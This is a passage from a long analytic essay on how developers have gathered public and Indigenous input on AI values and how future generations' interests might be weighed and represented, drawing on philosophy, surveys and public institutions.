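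About 21 per cent of the rules concerned impartiality, whereas none of the rules that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama 2 did. Avoiding harm accounted for 11 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for Claude and 73 per cent for Llama 2. Some rules came from a single community. Latino participants, for example, did not want a chatbot to call undocumented immigrants "illegal aliens".

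STELA gave groups a larger place than the other early exercises did, but it consulted them for insight and gave them no power to decide. None of the four communities was Indigenous or had a governing body to consult. Bergman and colleagues do not report training a model on the rules. They also leave open what to do when communities want incompatible things, or when a community's rule conflicts with human rights.

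### Letting a model draft the agreement

Another Google DeepMind team built the Habermas Machine, which uses language models to write statements that a group can endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Most came from an online convenience sample, but the team also recruited a representative sample for a virtual citizens' assembly. A citizens' assembly is a type of mini-public, a small group that learns about an issue, deliberates and makes recommendations.

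People worked in groups of about five on questions of British policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each wrote a private opinion. One model drafted many group statements, a second predicted how each person would rank them, and the system used those predictions in a simulated election to pick the best. The participants then ranked the leading statements themselves, criticised the winner and ranked a set of revised versions. In a separate test, groups preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result does not show that the machine would outperform a professional.

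The trial was not about AI values and did not change how any chatbot behaves, but a developer could use the same tool to draft a constitution. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that once the machine had taken people's criticisms into account, it gave minority views more than proportional weight. This is promising, but a minority in a group of five is one or two people, and the machine always receives their comments. If a developer divided the 1,000 people in the stories case into 200 groups of five, at least 196 groups would contain no member of the minority people.

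The same article warns that the model predicting people's rankings may misread those who naturally write in non-standard English or another language. If members of a small people took part, the machine could then count them as supporting something they oppose. Groups also became less divided during the process, which is welcome when neighbours are arguing about the voting age. But when four people discuss their ceremonies with many more outsiders, moving closer together might just mean that the four have given way.

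### Exercises since 2025

The newer exercises cover more countries and are more closely linked to models that people use. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Around a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices.

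OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

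This survey probably affected deployed models more directly than any of the earlier exercises, because OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec. But OpenAI designed the survey to reveal individual preferences on specific prompts, and says that it did not necessarily capture broader social effects. A member of the people in the stories case could have ranked an answer that declines to retell a story above one that retells it. Her ranking would not have shown that her council had already decided the matter. OpenAI would have taken that decision into account only if someone there happened to read her explanation and acted on it.

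The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues is the largest of these exercises by number of participants. According to the project's *Democracy and AI*, it held six dialogues in 2025 with more than 10,000 people from over 70 countries. Participants spend 15 to 60 minutes online answering questions and responding to one another's views. In one result, 58 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. The organisers report that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and plan evaluations. Such uses influence what institutions look for in a model, which is less direct than training a model on the results.

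The Collective Intelligence Project invites companies, governments, research laboratories and civil society groups to add questions to its *Global Dialogues* or commission a dialogue on a subject they choose. An Indigenous organisation could do this to learn what thousands of outsiders think about restricted knowledge, which might help it in a negotiation.

A small people might gain more from Weval, another of the project's tools, which lets people outside AI companies write tests for models. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that such tests influenced model tuning and release planning in 2025. Before Sri Lanka's local elections that year, local civil society groups helped test models on practical questions about voting, and most of the models gave generic and irrelevant answers. Unlike a survey answer, a test result does not count for less when few people share the concern behind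 it. If a people's test showed that a model retold restricted stories, the finding would be equally clear however few members the people had, though the developer could still ignore it.

For 2026 the project planned to expand further in the Global South and publish an annual index of trust in AI and expectations of it. It also planned to question the same people repeatedly, which could show how their views change as AI spreads.

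### Processes that Indigenous people convened

Indigenous people have also held their own discussions about AI, without a company's invitation. In March and May 2019, Indigenous scholars, artists and technologists from North America, Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific met in Honolulu for the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence workshops. They asked how their peoples might want to relate to AI, which left open the option of having nothing to do with it. Their 2020 position paper brings together essays, artworks, descriptions of prototypes and guidelines, one of which recommends designing AI systems in partnership with specific communities. The paper deliberately avoids offering a single Indigenous view. Filtering for group-aware consensus would have discarded much of this variety for lack of agreement.

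Other processes are ways of working more than events. Tikanga in Technology, a Māori-led research programme at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, studies how data systems could follow *tikanga*, or Māori customary practice. Country Centred Design comes from Old Ways, New, a consultancy that the Aboriginal designer Angie Abdilla founded in Australia. It starts from Country, which in Aboriginal usage means land, water and sky together with the people, ancestors and other beings that belong to them. Polis can record an obligation to a river or an ancestor only as the opinion of a person who mentions it.

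Indigenous people also convened a workshop in Chiapas, Mexico, in May 2026, three months after the gathering in Texcoco.

Deliberations like the Honolulu workshops are better at identifying the right questions than at settling them for a particular people. The participants were not delegates of their nations, so their guidelines do not amount to those nations' consent. The workshops also placed no obligations on AI companies.

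### Who chose the question, and who could refuse

| Process | Who chose the question | Who could reject the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | The researchers, though participants could add statements | The researchers and Anthropic |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | The researchers | The researchers; no deployed model was at stake |
| STELA | The researchers and outside experts, with suggestions from participants | The researchers; no deployed model was at stake |
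| Habermas Machine | The researchers | Each small group, by ranking another statement higher |
| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Global Dialogues | The organisers and their partners | Any institution that received the findings |
| Honolulu workshops | Indigenous organisers and participants | Participants, for their own work; AI companies could ignore it |

In the exercises that companies and researchers ran, a participant could decline to take part, but no group could veto what a developer did to it. The organizers also tended to assume there would be a chatbot and ask only how it should behave. Moats and Ganguly observe that most of OpenAI's ten teams asked people for rules rather than their worries about AI. They want exercises that leave participants free to conclude that their community does not need AI at all. In the stories case, the equivalent would be giving the people concerned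 a chance to keep their ceremonies out of the model before anyone asked the public how the model should recount them.

Critics often complain that such exercises are not binding. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris, of the civic technology organisation PopVox, who calls participation with nothing at stake "market research". Her complaint is fair when a company advertises an exercise as democratic. But a binding result would be worse for the four members than an advisory one, because a developer that had to obey a vote of all 1,000 people would have to retell the stories.

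Future people were represented even less. In the six exercises that companies and researchers ran, the organisers did not appoint anyone to speak for future people or ask participants to play the part of a future generation as some experimenters outside AI have done. The processes that Indigenous people convened are more promising because they often draw on traditions that include duties to descendants, as Māori data governance does. A developer that consulted Māori institutions would hear from people who regard those duties as part of their job, whereas a survey respondent has to think of future people unprompted.

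## Working out what future people's interests are

The developer in the stories case can ask the council what it wants, but it can't ask people who will be born over the next century. They have no preferences yet, and those they eventually have will depend partly on what the developer does. Suppose its model retells the ceremonial stories for 40 years to anyone who is curious. Children of the people grow up among outsiders who already know the stories, and when a researcher surveys those children as adults, few of them see any point in a restriction. The developer could not cite that survey as proof that it had chosen well, because its choice helped produce the answers. If the model had declined to retell the stories, the restriction might have mattered a great deal to them.

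AI models that children talk to every day could shape their views on many subjects, including how much to trust AI. A developer therefore needs some idea of what is good for future people that doesn't depend on what they will say they want. It also needs an answer to philosophers who doubt that future people have any claims on the living.

### Whether the unborn can have rights

The philosopher Richard De George argued that future generations cannot now have anything, including rights, because they do not yet exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* replies that they will have rights once they exist, and that people acting now can violate those later rights. Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), gives the example of a landowner who leaves a man-trap on his land, where it maims a five-year-old ten years later. The child has rights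 when the trap injures her, even though she did not exist when he left it.

The interest theory of rights allows rights for both newborn babies and people not yet born. Under the choice theory, only those who can release others from a duty or hold them to it have rights, so people born in 2226 have no rights against today's developers. The same reasoning would deny rights to newborn babies, which few people accept.

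We can have duties to future people without knowing who they will be. A factory owner, for example, has a duty not to poison a river even without knowing who will live downstream. Saying that whoever is born will have rights does not imply that anyone has a right to be born, so a couple who decide not to have children do not wrong any child.

### The non-identity problem

It is harder to explain how a decision now can make people in the distant future worse off. Parfit compares two disasters. In the first, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands of people. They would have been born whether or not he checked the tank, so his laziness made them worse off.

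In the second case, a community chooses a risky energy policy because it slightly raises living standards, and a similar disaster follows two centuries later. But the policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive their children. A child conceived a month later grows from different cells and is a different person. Parfit supposes that after two centuries, nobody alive would have been born under the safe policy. The victims' lives are worth living despite the disaster, and their only alternative was never to exist, so the policy was not worse for any of them.

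Small causes can change who is born. Parfit mentions the British miners' strike of 1974, which made television close down an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. The European Commission estimated that Erasmus, its student exchange programme, may have led to more than a million babies. An AI model that millions of people consult about jobs and partners would have similar effects. If a woman born in 2226 complained that the model had ruined her people's ceremonies, the developer could answer that she would never have been born without it. The developer could not say this to the four living members, who existed before the model did.

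*The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the problem arises from three beliefs that cannot all be true. The first is that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse for somebody. The second is that giving someone a life worth living does not make things worse for her if she could not have existed otherwise. The third is that acts like choosing the risky policy are wrong.

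David Boonin gives up the third belief. He thinks people condemn such choices because they confuse them with ordinary cases, in which a person who is badly off has usually been made worse off. This is hard to test, and many philosophers who keep the distinction in mind still think the choices are wrong. Boonin's view would also excuse a great deal, since almost any large policy affects when people conceive.

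Parfit gives up the first belief. He imagines a government that can afford only one of two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women for a condition that would otherwise give their children a handicap. The other would advise women with a different condition to wait two months before conceiving. Each would lead to 1,000 more births a year without the handicap, but the first would help particular children, while the second would lead to different children being born. Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile. He concludes that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than others who might have lived instead.

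A developer can apply this impersonal principle by comparing the lives people would lead under two designs, without asking whether they would be the same people. This is harder when the designs lead to different numbers of people, which Parfit admits is the usual case. If the developer adds up everyone's well-being, an enormous population with lives barely worth living can rank above a smaller one that is flourishing, a result philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. If the developer averages well-being instead, the birth of a happy child can count as a loss because earlier generations were happier still. Few choices about how a chatbot behaves are meant to change the size of the population, so a developer can often treat the numbers as equal, as an approximation.

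Other philosophers accept that a wrong must be done to someone, but deny that it must leave that person worse off. Gregory Kavka imagines a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and sell it into slavery for $50,000. The child would not have existed without the contract, but everyone has a right not to be a slave. James Woodward describes a ticket agent who refuses to sell a man a seat on a plane because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard, so the refusal saved the man's life, but the agent still wronged him. On a related view, an act harms a person if it leaves her below a minimum she is entitled to, whatever would have happened otherwise.

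Parfit questions whether an act can violate someone's rights if she does not regret it and would even applaud it. David Velleman answers that a person does not waive her right to a decent start in life by being glad to be alive. The case of the man who missed the plane supports Velleman's answer, since the man could be glad to be alive and still complain about the agent.

The bigger weakness of the rights approach is that it covers only harms that leave people below the minimum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, living people presumably don't violate future people's rights by failing to sustain valuable parts of the present way of life for them. The approach would therefore protect a people's later members from hunger, but perhaps not from losing their ceremonies. One way round this is to let the minimum depend on history. If a state once tried to destroy a people's culture,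 an adequate life for that people's later members might include having the culture back.

A duty owed to a continuing people avoids the problem more directly. The developer's choice may change which individuals are born, but on the corporate view of group rights, the people itself exists either way, so the choice can make it worse off. *Social groups and normative individualism* defends the underlying idea that a group can itself be the subject of moral concern. Individualists will still object that this doesn't identify any person whose life is worse.

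We can owe duties to future people without treating the group as a separate being. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, mention duties owed to future people "de dicto", meaning under a description that different individuals could fit. A couple planning a family can save for "our first child" before anyone knows which child that will be. An AI developer could likewise owe something to "the members of this people in 2126", whoever they turn out to be.

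A continuing community can also give its own members duties to their successors. De-Shalit (1998), in *Future generations, obligations to*, considers this perhaps the most plausible basis for obligations to the future. But a company outside the community needs a different reason, such as the ordinary duty not to damage what belongs to someone else. A duty to the continuing people fits the stories best. The impersonal principle and a minimum set of rights are more useful for the effects of AI on the world's population, which is not organised as a people.

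### Discounting later lives

Economists usually count a future gain or loss for less than a present one. At an annual discount rate r, N lives that are t years away count as

N / (1 + r)^t

lives today. At 3 per cent, 1,000 lives 200 years away come to 1,000 / 1.03^200, or about 2.7. A government that applied this rate to lives would save three people today in preference to 1,000 people two centuries from now. In the stories case, if four members of the people alive in 100 years would each lose 50 units, their total loss of 200 would count as about 10.

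Whether discounting is reasonable depends on the developer's reason for it. Discounting for time alone means giving a person's well-being less weight just because she lives later. Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey, John Rawls and Parfit all rejected it, and Schmidt and Barrett report that most philosophers reject it too. A painful illness in 2226 will hurt as much as one today. Some defend a small discount rate by arguing that it is permissible to care more about people who are closer to us, but this is a weak argument for a company whose product affects strangers in every generation.

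Discounting for uncertainty is easier to defend. If humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of dying out each year, its chance of surviving for 200 years is 0.999^200, or about 82 per cent. The 1,000 lives then count as about 820. This discount allows for the possibility that future people will never exist, without treating them as less important.

Uncertainty doesn't always grow at a steady rate, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a prediction that some resource will have run out is more likely to be true for a later date. Once a model has told a secret story to millions of people, the developer can be almost as sure that the story will be public in 100 years as in ten. Estimating the probability of each effect is therefore more accurate than applying one rate to them all.

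Economists also discount because they expect later people to be richer. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, people will be about seven times as rich in a century, and an extra $100 will matter less to them. This is a reason to discount money and things that money can replace. Richer descendants could not buy back the secrecy of a ceremony, so their wealth would be no reason to discount that loss. If we discount only for the 0.1 per cent annual risk of extinction, the descendants' 200 units would count as about 181. If later people turn out to be poorer, an extra $100 will matter more to them than it does to people today.

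Refusing to discount for time alone lets future interests overwhelm present ones only if the developer also adds up all the benefits. Schmidt and Barrett cite an estimate of 10^14 future people even if humanity never leaves Earth, about 10,000 for every person now alive. If benefits are summed, a tiny benefit to each could outweigh a disaster today. But one can hold that a life in 2226 matters as much as a life now and still deny that many trivial gains justify a serious wrong.

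### Three substitutes for preferences

Needs are easier to predict than preferences. People who go without food become apathetic and suffer organ damage, wherever and whenever they live. A developer can be confident that people in 2126 will need food and health care, even if they get them in ways nobody has thought of yet.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum extends this approach to central capabilities, which are things people must be able to do to live a decent life, such as forming their own view of how to live. Capabilities are particularly relevant to AI because people could come to rely on a model so heavily that they could no longer make an important decision without it. They might be content, and a survey of their preferences would show no problem, but they would have lost a capability. The strongest reason to use needs and capabilities is that they can reveal harms that aren't apparent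 from people's preferences.

The main weakness of such lists is that they are general. Everyone needs some kind of community, but no list includes a particular people's ceremonies, and members of that people could meet every item without them. Critics such as Richard Arneson also object that any line between enough and not enough is arbitrary. The objection matters less for serious hunger than for a capability such as independent judgement, which people have to different degrees.

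Rawls's principle of just savings concerns what each generation should pass on. He imagines people choosing a principle without knowing which generation they belong to. At first he assumed they cared about their descendants, since otherwise they might save nothing. He later replaced this assumption with a requirement that they choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. The principle requires each generation to save until just institutions are secure. After that, each generation must maintain them and leave at least the equivalent of what it received, but it need not make its successors ever richer.

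This test is attractive because living people know what it is like to inherit other people's decisions. Suppose developers in 1926 had trained AI models on the majority's views about women and Indigenous peoples. Few people today would want those developers to have made the models hard to change. By the same reasoning, today's developers should avoid value lock-in, where one period's values become very hard for later people to change.

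But Rawls was mainly asking how much to save, and his answer is much less helpful about which customs to keep. In the stories case, it supports protecting the council's ability to decide but gives no guidance on what the council should decide. His answer also depends on each generation's idea of justice. Many people in 1926 thought their institutions were already just and would have seen no problem in passing them on unchanged.

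Keeping options open requires the fewest guesses about later values. If the model declines to tell a story, the people's later members can still share it, but once the model has told it, they can no longer restrict it. The case for this approach is strongest when only one of the choices is reversible. Schmidt and Barrett apply a similar idea to institutions. Since nobody can design the right institutions for the distant future, they suggest making present ones better at improving themselves through experiments and learning.

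The drawback of trying to keep options open is that every choice closes some, and counting them does not show which are worth keeping. Declining to retell a people's story preserves it only if someone among them keeps telling it. If the last custodian died without a successor, a recording that the people controlled would keep more options open than silence. Outsiders who would have enjoyed the stories may also die before anyone reconsiders. A developer could use needs and capabilities to set a minimum that no design may threaten, and give extra weight to reversibility where people disagree about values beyond that minimum.

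### Predicting what people will value

Value forecasting is the proposal to predict later values from past trends and use the predictions when deciding how an AI system should behave. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) tested whether language models could make such predictions about the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes since 1972. The models received past results for a question and predicted a later one. In a test on 16 questions, an older OpenAI model predicted the 2024 results from a 2010 starting point with an average error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. This comparison may overstate the model's forecasting ability, because its training data ran until 2021 and could have included survey results from after 2010.

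A cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training data ended before the 2024 survey began. The share of Americans who said that same-sex relations were "not wrong at all" had risen from 11 per cent in 1973 to 62 per cent in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69 per cent for 2024, but the survey found 55 per cent. A change in method may explain part of the fall. The survey combined web, telephone and face-to-face interviews in 2021 but relied mainly on the web in 2024, and people may answer sensitive questions more frankly online. Support for abortion for any reason rose over the same three years, so a forecaster who assumed that all attitudes would move in the same direction would also have been wrong.

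Newer models may forecast people's values more accurately, but that would not show what people *should* value. Someone in 1700 who correctly predicted another century of slavery would have learned nothing about whether slavery was right. Ghenis accepts this and treats forecasts as information for democratic debate. One could instead predict what people would value if they were richer or better informed, but whoever chose those conditions would be making a moral judgement about which circumstances lead to good values.

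A forecast could also help bring about what it predicts. If a developer predicted that people would stop caring about restricted knowledge and trained its model to treat all knowledge as public, the model's users might come to agree. And a national survey can reveal little about the future of a people with four members. Forecasting is more useful for finding out how uncertain later values are. The unexpected fall in 2024 is a reason not to make an AI system's rules depend on a trend continuing.

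### Descendants as members of the people

In some Indigenous traditions, future people already belong to the people, whereas the discussion so far has treated them as strangers whose interests the living have to guess. The Spinoff's *We are all ancestors in training* (2026) reports that the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois Confederacy, a group of six nations in eastern North America, are credited with the principle that people should weigh every significant decision against its effects seven generations ahead. New Zealand Geographic's *Uncle Tangaroa and the mokopuna* attributes a similar duty to many North American nations, and quotes an instruction to keep in view "the unborn of the future nation", which places the unborn inside the nation. Both are New Zealand magazines describing traditions from another continent, so they are weak evidence of how Haudenosaunee people themselves understand the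 principle.

In *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice* (2022), Krushil Watene, a philosopher who belongs to several Māori tribal communities, explains the Māori concept of *whakapapa*. The word literally means "to place in layers", and it refers to a system of relationships that connects ancestors, living people and descendants with one another and with the natural world. Watene points out that the living also depend on their descendants, who will decide how to remember them and whether to carry on what they hoped for, while Western philosophers often stress that future people are powerless against the living.

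This view connects what future people are owed to whether a group has interests of its own. If descendants already belong to the people in the stories case, the four living members are only part of the group that holds the right, and their 200 units measure only their own loss. The non-identity problem also has less force, because the duty is to whoever comes next in the line. The council would be looking after the stories for others as well as for itself, which could limit what it may agree to. For example, it might have the authority to license a story for five years but not to give it away for ever.

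None of this shows that the restriction must stay. Watene describes *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, as an evolving tradition, and emphasises how Polynesian voyagers adapted their knowledge to new places. She also discusses *rāhui*, temporary restrictions such as closing a fishing ground until the fish recover. A community gives something up for a time and can lift the restriction when conditions change. A people with a custom like this might prefer to restrict its data for a fixed period and then decide again.

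Counting descendants as part of a people does not establish what they will want. Leaders could invoke the unborn to silence living critics, who could not check the claim. A young member who wants to change a custom is also a descendant of earlier generations, and unlike the unborn, she can say what she thinks.

A developer also should not assume that every Indigenous people thinks this way. In *Post Hegemonic Futures*, Christine Winter criticises theorists who treat Western ideas about individuals and time as if they were universal. Applying Māori ideas to a people in the Amazon would be a similar mistake. The developer in the stories case should ask the council whether its people counts the unborn among its members and, if so, what the living may decide without them.

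## Choosing who speaks for future people

Voters authorise a representative by electing her and hold her to account by voting her out. People born in 2126 cannot elect or remove anyone who speaks for them today, so their proxy could misunderstand their needs for her whole career without hearing a complaint from them. A council may be able to speak for its people's future members if its customs give it that duty, but most of those who will live with the effects of today's AI models have no such council.

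### What could make a proxy legitimate

Some philosophers doubt that future people have any claim to representation. Schmidt and Barrett describe two common principles for deciding who should have a say. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, and the all-subjected principle includes everyone it binds. Both seem to cover future people, but the non-identity problem casts doubt on the first, because a decision that changes who is born may not make anyone worse off. Ludvig Beckman challenges the second by arguing that present governments cannot rule over future people, who will be free to repeal any law they inherit.

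Beckman's argument works well for an ordinary law, or for a sentence in a model's constitution that a later developer can delete, but badly for anything later people cannot undo, such as telling millions of users a secret story or publishing a model's weights. The case for a proxy is therefore strongest when a decision is hard to reverse.

Others compare the proxy to a guardian. Children don't choose their guardians, but a guardian still has a duty to act in a child's interests. This comparison explains what a proxy owes future people, but not how to choose the proxy. *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* (Byskov and Hyams, 2022) proposes a way to choose. It starts from the political theorist Michael Saward's view that representation is a claim to speak for people, which those people can accept or reject. Future people can't respond, so Byskov and Hyams ask whom we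 could reasonably expect them to accept. They compare this with a relative who consents to treatment for an unconscious patient and must consider what the patient would have wanted.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an imagined agreement adds nothing to arguments of this kind, because if a proposal is fair, its fairness is the reason to adopt it. Byskov and Hyams don't take a side, but they point out that anyone who agrees with Dworkin can read their criterion as requiring the proxy to consider future interests fairly.

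Since anybody can announce that future people would approve of him, Byskov and Hyams add two tests:

1. The proxy must, to a reasonable degree, have lived with the kind of harm that future people are likely to face.
2. The proxy must be motivated enough to represent future people's interests fairly against those of the living.

Candidates can easily fake motivation, so Byskov and Hyams rely on psychological research suggesting that similar experiences produce empathy and that empathy leads people to help. Both tests then favour people whom climate change has already harmed.

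One worry is that flood victims acting as proxies for future people might prefer quick compensation, paid for with debts that later people will have to repay. Byskov and Hyams reply that many policies, such as reducing inequality, help both groups, and that empathy would restrain the victims. This seems optimistic, because people who need help now have a strong reason to put it first. Byskov and Hyams have a better answer to the objection that such proxies would neglect the living. They want proxies to argue only for future people and leave the balancing to the institution in which they sit.

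The first test is harder to apply to AI because nobody has yet spent a whole life alongside advanced AI models, whereas a flood in 2126 will probably feel much like a flood today. The test is easier to apply in the stories case. If outsiders published a people's ceremonies two generations ago, living members of that people know what it is like to inherit such a decision.

### Four public offices

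Several countries have set up public bodies to protect long-term interests. These bodies differ in who chooses their members and in what they can do.

| Body | Who chooses it | Strongest power | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations | The speaker of parliament | Asking for time to comment on bills, which could delay them | Served one term, 2001–2006; since abolished |
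| Hungary's commissioner for future generations | Parliament | Investigating complaints and seeking a halt to environmental damage | Independent 2008–2011; then reduced to a deputy |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner | Welsh ministers | Reviewing public bodies and making recommendations | In office since 2016 |
| Finland's Committee for the Future | Parliament, from its own members | Reporting on the long term and replying to the government's report on the future | Permanent since 2000 |

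Israel's commissioner, a retired judge, could demand information from the government and comment on bills in a dozen policy areas. Members of parliament complained that the commission interfered with their work and cost too much. They did not appoint a successor when his term ended, and they abolished the office in 2010.

Hungary's commissioner for future generations lost his independence when a new constitution came into force in 2012. The constitution merged several specialised ombudsmen into one office, and the commissioner became a deputy who can propose action but usually needs the chief ombudsman to take it. The government said the merger would make the system more coherent, while critics saw it as part of a wider weakening of checks on the government.

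The Welsh office has survived, but many people in Wales think it is too weak. Minnis (2026) explains in *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* that the Act sets well-being goals and duties for public bodies, which the commissioner and the Auditor General oversee. In *Fit for the Future?* (2026), the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee found that the commissioner's formal reviews were an effective way to hold public bodies to account. But an accounting rule stopped the commissioner from carrying money over between years to pay for them. The committee also reported complaints about the Act's "lack of teeth". It asked the next government to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges, and letting parliament instead of ministers appoint and fund the office.

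One member of the committee, the former minister Mick Antoniw, went further. According to the Caerphilly Observer, he suggested that the commissioner has few powers, if any, to hold public bodies to account, and warned that the Act could become a "bureaucratic tick-box exercise". The Welsh Government was more positive, and in a written answer published by the Senedd (2026) it credited the commissioner with helping to bring about a 2023 duty on socially responsible procurement. Neither assessment is independent, because Antoniw helped scrutinise the original bill and the government appoints the commissioner.

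Finland's committee consists of 17 ordinary members of parliament, whom voters can remove. It studies technology and other long-term questions but rarely handles bills, so other politicians have little reason to abolish it. Of the four bodies, the two that could most easily obstruct others lost their powers, while the two that mainly advise survived. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary's office might have lost its independence anyway during such a large constitutional change. Still, a developer that gives a proxy real power should expect pressure to take that power away as soon as the proxy uses it.

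### Courts, seats and extra votes

A court can do more than an adviser because the government has to obey it. In *Oposa v. Factoran* (1993), a group of children, represented by their parents, sued the Philippine government to make it cancel logging licences. The Supreme Court held that they could sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for generations to come. The ruling only allowed the case to go ahead. The court cancelled no licences, and the plaintiffs did not pursue the case to a final judgment. Critics also say the court did not need to mention the unborn, since the children could have sued for themselves alone.

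Germany's Constitutional Court took a more cautious approach in 2021. It ruled for young people who had challenged the country's climate law, because the law postponed so much of the work of cutting emissions that it threatened their own freedom later in life. That reasoning protects young people who will still be alive in 2060, but people born afterwards benefit only if they happen to share the same interests.

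Another proposal is to reserve seats in parliament for proxies who represent future people. The political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested letting environmental groups elect these proxies, but this would give one political movement the right to define what future people want. Kristian Skagen Ekeli has proposed letting one third of a legislature delay a bill until after the next election if the bill could seriously harm future people. A power to delay makes a small number of seats more useful. On a panel of 100, five proxies would lose almost every vote on their own, but with 29 allies they could force a delay.

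Young people can also hold seats, for example through quotas. They will live with today's decisions for longer than their elders, and a 16-year-old can say in person what she wants. But she will probably have died before most people born in 2126 are adults, and she has interests they don't share, such as cheaper university places.

Demeny voting, which the demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986, would let parents vote on behalf of their children. German politicians have proposed a version of it, and in 2011 Hungary's government considered giving mothers an extra vote, but neither country adopted the idea. Supporters argue that children are citizens with interests and that their parents know those interests best. But parents might use the votes for themselves, and people without children would lose influence. Baumann (2020), in *Representing future generations in the political process*,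 is sceptical of a similar proposal to weight votes by age. He thinks that "one man, one vote" is a natural point of agreement, and that unequal votes would invite abuse.

Extra votes for parents also represent only children already born, and they do little for small groups. If each of the 1,000 people in the stories case cast one extra vote for a child, the four members would have 8 votes and the outsiders 1,992, so the members' share would still be 0.4 per cent.

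Members of a mini-public don't need donors or re-election, so they can recommend something unpopular without risking their jobs. Some theorists propose adding a permanent, randomly chosen chamber to the legislature. Random selection is fair among the living, but it doesn't give anyone a mandate from future people. Participants may also think no further ahead than anyone else unless the organisers ask them to.

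### Paying people according to later judgement

Accountability might still be possible if today's decision makers had a stake in what later people thought of them. Baumann describes a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to regularly survey people about decisions made 10, 20 or 30 years earlier. Traders would bet on the results of future surveys, and the market's odds would give an early estimate of how people will judge a policy.

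Baumann extends this to a financial asset that every living citizen would receive. It would pay out after 100 years, and the amount would depend on how people alive then rated their approval of earlier people's actions, from 0 to 10. Today's holders would be dead by then, but they could sell the asset at any time. If a government did something that traders expected later people to condemn, the asset's price would fall and its holders would lose money at once.

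The incentive would be weak unless the payments were very large. Suppose each point of approval added $100 to the payment. If investors could earn 3 per cent a year elsewhere, $100 in a century would be worth 100 / 1.03^100 today, or about $5.20. A decision that lowered expected approval by one point would therefore cost each holder about $5. Traders also have little information about what people will think a century from now.

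The deeper problem is that a decision can cause people to approve of it, as in the imagined survey of the people's grown children. Rewarding approval would therefore also reward propaganda. Baumann suggests also measuring later people's well-being and whether they formed their judgements freely. This would help, but someone today would have to define a free judgement.

For an AI developer, shorter periods are more realistic. It could hold back part of its executives' bonuses for ten years, then let an independent panel decide how much to pay. The panel's members would know what the model had done, and some could have been children when the developer released it. They would not, however, be judging on behalf of people in 2126.

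### The UN declaration of 2024

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the UN Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. Governments pledged in the declaration to take future generations into account in their decisions, but it isn't a treaty and doesn't give anyone a seat, a vote or a right to sue.

The UN declaration is also more modest than some earlier plans. According to Schmidt and Barrett, the proposals the UN was considering after a 2021 report included a special envoy and a council of trustees as well as a declaration. The declaration notes the plan for an envoy but does not create the post. The General Assembly is due to review progress in the session that begins in September 2028.

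Some governments and parliaments have made changes since then. In December 2024 the European Commission gained a member whose responsibilities include fairness between generations. *Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), a discussion paper from the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, proposes new ways for the Welsh parliament to consider the long term. It also reports that Scotland's parliament agreed to dissolve its Futures Forum, a separate company, and set up a service within the parliament instead. Neither the declaration nor these changes require an AI company to consult anyone.

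### Language models as proxies

A developer could ask a language model to speak as a citizen of 2126. This would cost almost nothing, and the model could take part in every meeting. *Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?* (Scheuermann and Aristidou, 2024) argues that AI could give a voice to people whom decision makers now overlook. It distinguishes a right to speak from a right to decide. A model with neither right could still organise a meeting, for example by reserving time on the agenda for future people's concerns. A model with only the right to speak would act as a consultant, and one with both rights could vote like a human member. Scheuermann and Aristidou think giving models the right to decide raises serious ethical questions.

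Whether a consultant of this kind would help depends on why the decision makers left future people out. In *Algorithms in the room*, Mills and Sætra (2025) distinguish views that decision makers overlook from views that they oppose. A model might remind a busy product team that people can't take back a story once they have told it. It would do little to persuade a company that already knew this and wanted the extra users. Mills and Sætra also point out that giving information to people in power is different from changing who has power.

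Simulated voices may also affect people's feelings more than their decisions. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, an AI-written letter from a future person, or an AI-written letter framed as coming from their own future child. Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policies or donations to an environmental charity.

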